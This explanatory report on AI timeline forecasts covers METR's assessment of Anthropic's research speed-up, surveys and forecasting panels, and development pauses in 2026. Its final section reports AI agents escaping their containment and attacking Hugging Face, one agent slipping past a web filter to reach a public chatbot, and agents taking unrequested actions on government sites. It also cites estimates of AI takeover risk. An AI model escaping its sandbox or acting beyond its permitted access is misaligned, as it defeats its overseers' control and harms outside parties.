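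METR's review is easier to trust because METR took no payment, kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could say where a redaction mattered. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. But METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised the redactions. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

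An earlier disclosure shows how much a public report can omit from the private version. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

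The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company considers "dramatically accelerated progress" reached when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already passed that threshold. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

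### Estimates of uplift from 1.04 to 12

METR's factor of two refers to how fast a whole company's models improve. Most earlier evidence was about how much AI helps individual workers, and those estimates vary far more.

The lowest estimates come from METR's experiment with software developers, which compared how long tasks took with and without AI and found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Developers who relied heavily on AI were reluctant to take part, or to submit tasks that they might have to do without it, so the sample underrepresented the work on which AI helps most. METR considers its result too low, mainly because of this selection bias.

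Anthropic instead asked its staff how much more productive AI made them, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that this figure is very unlikely to be literally true. It would mean that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical employees work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

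Part of the gap between 1.2 and 4 is probably real, because Anthropic's employees use the strongest models, sometimes before anyone else, and work at a company organised around them. But the two methods also measure different things. An experiment times a fixed task, while an employee asked about productivity may count extra work that was quick to do with AI but not worth doing without it. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a May survey of AI users. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

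Self-reports also tend to be too high. wunan (*wunan's shortform*) doubted earlier Anthropic figures (a median of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users) because developers in a previous METR experiment had overestimated how much AI was helping them. METR (2026) criticized the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

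Output records avoid the problem of self-reporting, but the value of what they count can change. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to that figure and got an uplift above 2 from coding agents in every one. He had to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes longer code or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

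By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting an average uplift of about 12 from the best internal model. They answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. The number is still relevant because doubling overall progress may require an uplift close to that.

### Why faster employees speed up progress less

AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. Extra labour directly helps only with the methods, and researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If all of a company's employees become 1.7 times as productive, its AI progress therefore speeds up by much less than a factor of 1.7.

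Cotra estimates the size of the difference with a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding new methods. The rate of progress in methods then grows with the square root of labour, so four times the labour doubles it. The estimate also assumes that better methods and more training compute each used to contribute half of overall progress, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate.

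If each employee becomes 1.7 times as productive:

progress in methods: √1.7 ≈ 1.3 times as fast  
overall progress: (0.5 × 1.3) + 0.5 = 1.15 times as fast

If overall progress becomes 1.7 times as fast:

progress in methods: (1.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 2.4 times as fast  
labour needed: 2.4² ≈ 5.8 times as much

So making researchers 1.7 times as productive speeds up progress by only 15%, and it would take almost six times the labour to make progress 1.7 times as fast. Cotra calculates that doubling the speed of progress would take four to nine times the labour. She then raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each further improvement then takes more work. The figure refers to making every researcher ten times as fast, which helps more than having ten times as many researchers, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

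Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls. The match only weakly supports either number, because her result depends heavily on the assumed model. If labour counts for two-thirds of progress in methods instead of half, the 5.8 above drops to about 3.7. It drops further if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. But METR's assessment is hard to reconcile with the lowest uplift estimates. If AI made Anthropic's staff only 1.2 times as productive, it can't have caused most of a doubling in progress.

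### How one measurement moved the forecasts

In November, Lifland and colleagues combined METR's figure of about a twofold acceleration with a guess that AI caused 80% of it, and concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the group's most aggressive version, had given a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026.

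In August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. By 10 November the whole group thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027, and they put a 35–65% chance on TED-AI before 2028, both without a substantial deliberate slowdown. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason. They used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
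| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the method treats uncertainty |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much uplift each extra point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago |
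| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027, if the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because the methods share most of their evidence, nearly all of it from one company. The research taste line is also a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Some of the methods extend a trend without letting further automation speed it up, which makes them cautious in that respect. The self-reported uplift method also leaves out this speedup, and it gives the latest date even though its input may be inflated.

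The earliest date comes from the full model and is a weak basis for planning. The model runs many simulations with different assumptions, and the forecasters kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Even in the most aggressive version, few simulations reached that speed-up, so the ones they kept are unusual. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They looked for the mistake that had led the model to make such a speed-up so unlikely, but reached no firm conclusion. Simulations from a model with an unknown fault may not be a good guide to later progress.

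The 1.7 figure is itself uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were 1.3 times the old one. If it is, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so the low end of METR's range would be close to his forecast.

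### The dispute that followed

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, reached a similar view to the AI Futures Project's. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of AI takeover over that year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as possible.

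Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. He also thinks METR's report should have surprised fewer people, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The report was more informative for forecasters who had discounted Anthropic's statements.

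Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees mainly about the feedback. Very fast progress requires a "software-only singularity", in which AIs keep finding better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, and each improvement helps them find the next. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he considers the evidence insufficient. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo replies that AI research will probably be fully automated soon, and that current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will then disappear quickly.

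METR's findings are relevant to only part of this disagreement. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, since a modest rise in capability seems to have brought a great deal of extra labour. He learned less about how much that labour adds to the total research effort. A doubling of the pace of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but a shortage of computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Some methods may also work only in larger models, so researchers can't discover them without more chips. Davidson updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but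 only moderately towards an explosion afterwards.

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but later grew less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. If Anthropic's researchers ran more experiments because they had more chips, AI caused less of the acceleration and the feedback is weaker. METR's 80% guess may account for this, but the redactions make it impossible to tell.

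Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from a SAR to TED-AI. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research. But they expect it to need data from other fields before it can match experts there, and collecting that data could be slow. METR studied only AI research, so its report should not change their minds about that step.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) reports that he and a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. An AI that could do their work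 might therefore improve models across many subjects at once. This is decent evidence about pre-training, but it doesn't show how AI would learn work whose quality is hard to measure. Patel concedes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but still can't do his video editor's job.

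## Surveys, forecasting panels and their track records

The people arguing over METR's report are a fairly small group, and many of them think about AI timelines for a living. The much wider group who answer surveys and sit on forecasting panels typically expect AI to match people around the middle of the century. Anyone who plans by that forecast should fund far more slow research than someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. How far to trust the forecast depends on exactly what the respondents were asked and how well the same kinds of people have predicted AI progress so far.

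### Asking the people who publish

Katja Grace has led four rounds of the best-known series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, explains in its *FAQ* that in 2023 the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI research venues, about 20,000 people. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI risk would not be especially likely to accept. The team paid respondents about $50 each. A total of 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%.

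That response rate is ordinary for a large survey of specialists, and a similar survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. It matters more whether the people who answered think differently from those who didn't. AI Impacts looked up details of non-respondents and found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer. Those in this group who did answer expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

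A bigger worry is that writing AI papers gives people no practice in forecasting. Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts sees little reason to believe the forecasts are highly reliable, but defends them as rough estimates that are often better than the unstated guesses behind policy. That is a fair defence of running the survey, but a planner also needs to know how rough the estimates are. The survey results offer a test of this, because different respondents answered differently worded versions of nearly the same question.

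### Every task and every occupation

Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when "full automation of labor" will be possible, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

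| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported similar dates from an older poll. The median respondent gave even odds by 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075, although the poll asked about an easier milestone, machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The large change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer.

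The two definitions don't explain the gap of almost seventy years in the 2023 survey. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the answers, taken literally, mean that for two generations AIs would do AI research better and more cheaply than people but still be unable to do some other occupation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, since businesses adopt technology slowly and many people would resist losing their jobs. But the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, though some respondents may have ignored them. The order of the questions may also matter. Before researchers reach the question about all occupations, they estimate dates for particular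 jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. They therefore have a hard case in mind, which someone asked about "every task" in the abstract may not.

Neither column, then, is the single expert forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions and showing how widely individuals disagree, instead of publishing one median. It expresses high confidence in showing the disagreement and only moderate confidence in combining the answers.

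### Asking for a year or a probability

The wording of each question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents name the years by which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimate the probability by fixed years. People with settled views would give the same forecast either way, but researchers' answers consistently imply later dates when they are asked for probabilities. In the 2016 survey, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 40 years away, while those who estimated probabilities put the chance within 40 years at 30%.

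The combined forecast also depends on how the individual answers are combined. The survey team fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. If three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 90%, 10% and 10%, the average is about 37% and the median is 10%. AI Impacts found that using the median instead of the average changes the result substantially, and had very low confidence about which is better.

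Answers about risk also depend on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey on human extinction, the median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage and about one in 15 million when they gave odds as "1 in X". Very few people can have a stable belief that produces both answers. AI researchers' answers seem to vary less, though that may be because the variations in wording they were given were milder. In the published report on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

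The surveys still show that many AI researchers take both AGI and its dangers seriously, and no plausible rewording of the questions would change that. They also show a good deal of uncertainty that is not visible in the medians. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so this forecast is closer to a no-pacing timeline than to an all-in one.

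The most recent survey reached more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The median researcher had expected AI to solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, but AI solved one the same month the results came out.

### Opinions that contain no date

Two other surveys often come up in arguments about timelines, though neither asked for a date. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 of its members whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76% thought it unlikely. People cite this as evidence that AGI is far away, but someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI within five years, if they think the missing ideas will come quickly or that AI will help find them. Companies also do more than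 scale up what they have. Since the survey, they have made much of their progress by training models on huge numbers of checkable problems and letting them work longer on each, and researchers might disagree about whether that counts as scaling or as a new approach.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on the other survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. "Slowing or stopping" covers anything from a few extra weeks of testing to a complete halt, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a delay researchers want. It also measures what they would support rather than what they expect, and companies and governments will make the decision. Still, a government that wanted to slow development would find it easier with most of the field on its side, so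 forecasts of a pause should give the survey some weight.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, so its organisers can see who changes their mind and, eventually, who was right. Large surveys, by contrast, contact people once a year at most and ask many of them to think about the subject for a quarter of an hour. LEAP includes AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of forecasting, mostly of geopolitical events.

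The panel's best-known number comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date for AGI as 2050, and the superforecasters' as 2047. AGI here means an AI system that:

- is commercially available;
- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
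- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is demanding, mostly because of the word "every". An AI that beat almost all programmers, lawyers and scientists but was poor at editing video would not meet it.

The median of 2050 is also easy to misread, because it is conditional. The panel first estimated the chance that AGI would exist at all before 2100, and the median expert gave 80%. The dates apply only if it does. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives rough unconditional figures:

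AGI by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%  
AGI by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%  
AGI by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

On these figures, the probability of AGI doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions, but the headline date of 2050 clearly makes the typical expert look somewhat more confident of AGI than they are.

There is no agreed test for AGI, so LEAP asked its panellists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Agreement might lag behind the technology, particularly if AI is excellent at most jobs and bad at a few. A similar question caused confusion when LEAP published its first results in November 2025. The panel had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can do the work of any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. According to early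 reports, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

After criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, adopted the wording of the question the experts had answered: the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. The panellists also had to choose the closest scenario, so someone could pick the rapid one even if AI had not yet cured any disease.

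### How 2050 and 2027 can both be on offer

In October 2026 the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review from the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares this with LEAP's 2050 and asks how anyone will score it, since the report doesn't define AGI. The report does publicly grade its own predictions, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

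Company leaders have given similar dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei telling the World Economic Forum that by 2026 or 2027, AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". The two uses of "almost" make this easier to satisfy than LEAP's definition, which includes every non-physical occupation.

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore comes from the different milestones. An Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist for years before AI met LEAP's standard, so LEAP members who expect that may agree with the AI Futures Project about coding. Some of the gap also comes from pacing, which LEAP's question allows for and the AI Futures Project assumes won't happen. LEAP's members also answered in the spring, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and METR published its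 assessment of Anthropic.

These differences do not explain the whole gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, while LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. TED-AI would be far more skilled than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional. It could still miss LEAP's standard by costing too much, staying inside one company or failing at a few occupations, but probably not for long. The panel and the AI Futures Project therefore also disagree about how AI will develop, mainly about whether AI that automates AI research will then quickly learn everything else.

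This disagreement matters a lot to anyone funding slow research. Consider a programme whose results will be ready in 2039 and are useful only if they arrive before AGI. On LEAP's figures, it keeps about 80% of its value. On the AI Futures Project's figures, the chance that TED-AI will not have arrived by 2028 is between 35% and 65%, and the programme keeps a smaller share of its value than that, because TED-AI could also arrive between 2028 and 2039. A long pause would raise that share. So a funder can't assume that the panel and the modellers roughly agree once their definitions are reconciled.

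Averaging also hides disagreement among LEAP's experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that in the panel's first results, the most optimistic quarter expected half of the sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040 to come from AI-discovered drugs, while the most pessimistic quarter expected a tenth.

### Scoring the recent forecasts

Because these forecasts differ so widely, it helps to check who has been right so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared about eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he is a member of LEAP and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he grades his own forecasts the same way as everyone else's and reports that several were poor.

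| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
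| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

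Most experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave lower forecasts than Todd for the first two rows, so their errors were larger than his. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders came closest, though most of them overestimated it. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. As an example of this optimism, Gizmodo cites Elon Musk's forecast in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

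The time-horizon forecasts from LEAP's eighth wave are especially revealing because METR's measurements were already public and forecasters had to predict only eight months ahead. The longest 80% horizon was then an hour and a half. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the expert and superforecaster predictions, with more than seven months to go.

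Their longer-term forecast seems to imply even slower progress. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes log2(8 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings. That would take about six months if the 80% horizon doubled every 131 days, as the 50% horizon has since 2023, and about nine months at the slower average rate since 2019. An expert who forecasts 2030 must therefore either expect the trend to slow abruptly or not have calculated when it would reach eight hours.

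The economic forecasts have a mixed record. Revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected and faster than in *AI 2027*, where the leading company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for frontier companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. People who expected fast technical progress to transform the economy at once would have done badly on this row, but dismissing the technology because the economy had not changed would have led to bad forecasts on nearly all the other rows.

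The groups have responded differently to their errors. LEAP asked its members twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a 1-to-10 scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' change, while the public's average barely moved. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do. They were among the slowest to foresee the progress in AI, but they now seem to take it more seriously than most.

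### What eighteen months can show

The experts' date of 2050 may well also be much too late, but the record supports this less strongly than the table suggests.

The errors are correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new trend, so everyone who had expected it to slow was wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons together. Several misses in the table are therefore largely the same mistake, not separate evidence that someone forecasts badly.

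A median that turns out to be far too late is not always a bad forecast, either. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and one event in fourteen with that probability should happen. Forecasts with probabilities attached are easier to grade fairly. In LEAP's early results, as Wladawsky-Berger reports, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The most pessimistic quarter gave 30%. A standard penalty is the square of the gap between the probability and what happened, counting a yes as 1:

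optimistic quarter: (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04  
pessimistic quarter: (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

The optimists did much better. They gave the event a probability of 0.81 and the pessimists gave it 0.30, so it was 2.7 times as likely on the optimists' view. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now put about 73% of their trust in the optimists. That is a substantial change from a single result, but it is far from settling which group is right. The result also concerns only mathematics, and an expert can be optimistic about mathematics without expecting AI to replace lawyers soon.

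There is direct evidence that predicting the next year's benchmarks correctly has little to do with holding the right AGI timeline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Both groups predicted 2025 about equally well. Those with longer timelines did very slightly better, but the difference was too small to mean anything. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagree less about how quickly benchmark scores will rise than about what will follow when they do, so a year of scores can't show which of them is right.

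The correct forecasts about GDP and jobs don't settle the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo either. Erdil can say they show a wide gap between benchmark performance and economic value. Kokotajlo can say he would expect an ordinary economy in 2026, because in the *AI 2027* scenario AI transforms AI research first and most of the economy later.

Correcting the experts' date for their past errors doesn't work, because the size of the correction depends on which error one chooses. Todd's FrontierMath forecast implied a wait of about four and a half years for a score that AI nearly reached in thirteen months, about a quarter of that time. Shrinking LEAP's 24-year wait for AGI in the same proportion would put AGI in 2032. The researchers who expected a major mathematical result in 2054 were predicting a wait of almost thirty years, but it took 21 months. Shrinking LEAP's wait in the same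 proportion as that error would put AGI in late 2027. The employment forecasts needed no correction, so using them would leave LEAP's date at 2050. Choosing between these dates requires knowing whether AGI by LEAP's definition is more like proving theorems or more like changing the labour market, and the experts already disagree about that.

The record does justify narrower adjustments. Experts' median forecasts of when AI will reach a given level on technical tasks with checkable answers have recently been too late, often by years, and extending the fast trend has worked better. Much alignment research depends on such milestones, because a test of model behaviour becomes obsolete when models get past it, and an Automated Coder mostly does work that a computer can check. Neither the survey medians nor the forecasts of 2027 for AI that can do every non-physical job have had a real test yet.

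One open prediction in the State of AI Report is that, in the year to October 2027, an autonomous team of AIs that sets its own agenda will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. This would be a better test of timeline forecasts than another benchmark result, because Kokotajlo expects it soon and people with long timelines mostly don't.

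## Pauses so far and forecasts of the next

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 apply only if nobody slows AI development much. Before 2026 there was very little evidence about how likely a slowdown was, because companies and governments had talked about pausing but had hardly ever tried it. In 2026, some development or distribution of frontier models stopped on four occasions.

| When | Who acted | What stopped | For how long |
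|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Distribution of Anthropic's two most advanced models | 19 days |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| September–October 2026 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 6 to 11 days, depending on the starting point |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

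### Promises, and one government order

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including some leading AI researchers, but no leading laboratory stopped.

Anthropic promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company withdrew that promise when it updated its safety policy in February 2026. It reasoned that a developer who stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. OpenAI's policy included a similar promise, and a few months later OpenAI did pause. A written commitment is therefore some evidence that a company will stop,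 but the company can rewrite it when competition gets harder.

In the first stoppage of 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). The government can evidently take a frontier model off the market without a new law. But a company ordered to withdraw finished models can still train the next one, so a government that wanted to delay AGI would also have to restrict training or research.

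### OpenAI's two pauses

During cybersecurity tests in the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment built to contain them and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei later cited this incident as a reason for pacing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first suspended research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each run before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller ones went ahead.

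OpenAI paused partly because of the attack and partly because it decided on 7 August that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

OpenAI used the time mainly to isolate its research systems better and monitor them more closely. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, and it says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delay to the product can't have been very long, though, because Fortune (2026) reported that the company was already releasing GPT-6 Astra by early September.

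The second pause began with a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation. The company stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

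OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider halt was probably shorter, at about six days. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided on it in the hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing unrequested actions by its agents on federal websites.

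OpenAI fully or mostly lifted each pause after fixing particular weaknesses. More pauses of this kind are likely because more capable agents will find more weaknesses, and OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again. But a company that stops to repair something has good reason to resume once the repair is done, so these pauses are poor evidence that anyone will stop for a year.

### Calls for a slowdown, and Anthropic's delay

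In September company leaders began to ask for an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that laboratories might need to slow down as AI automated more research and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Within days, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

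Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with China. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone. The other two required cooperation from other companies and governments, and Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

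The US government offered little of that support. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. But Condon reports that Trump then told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there.

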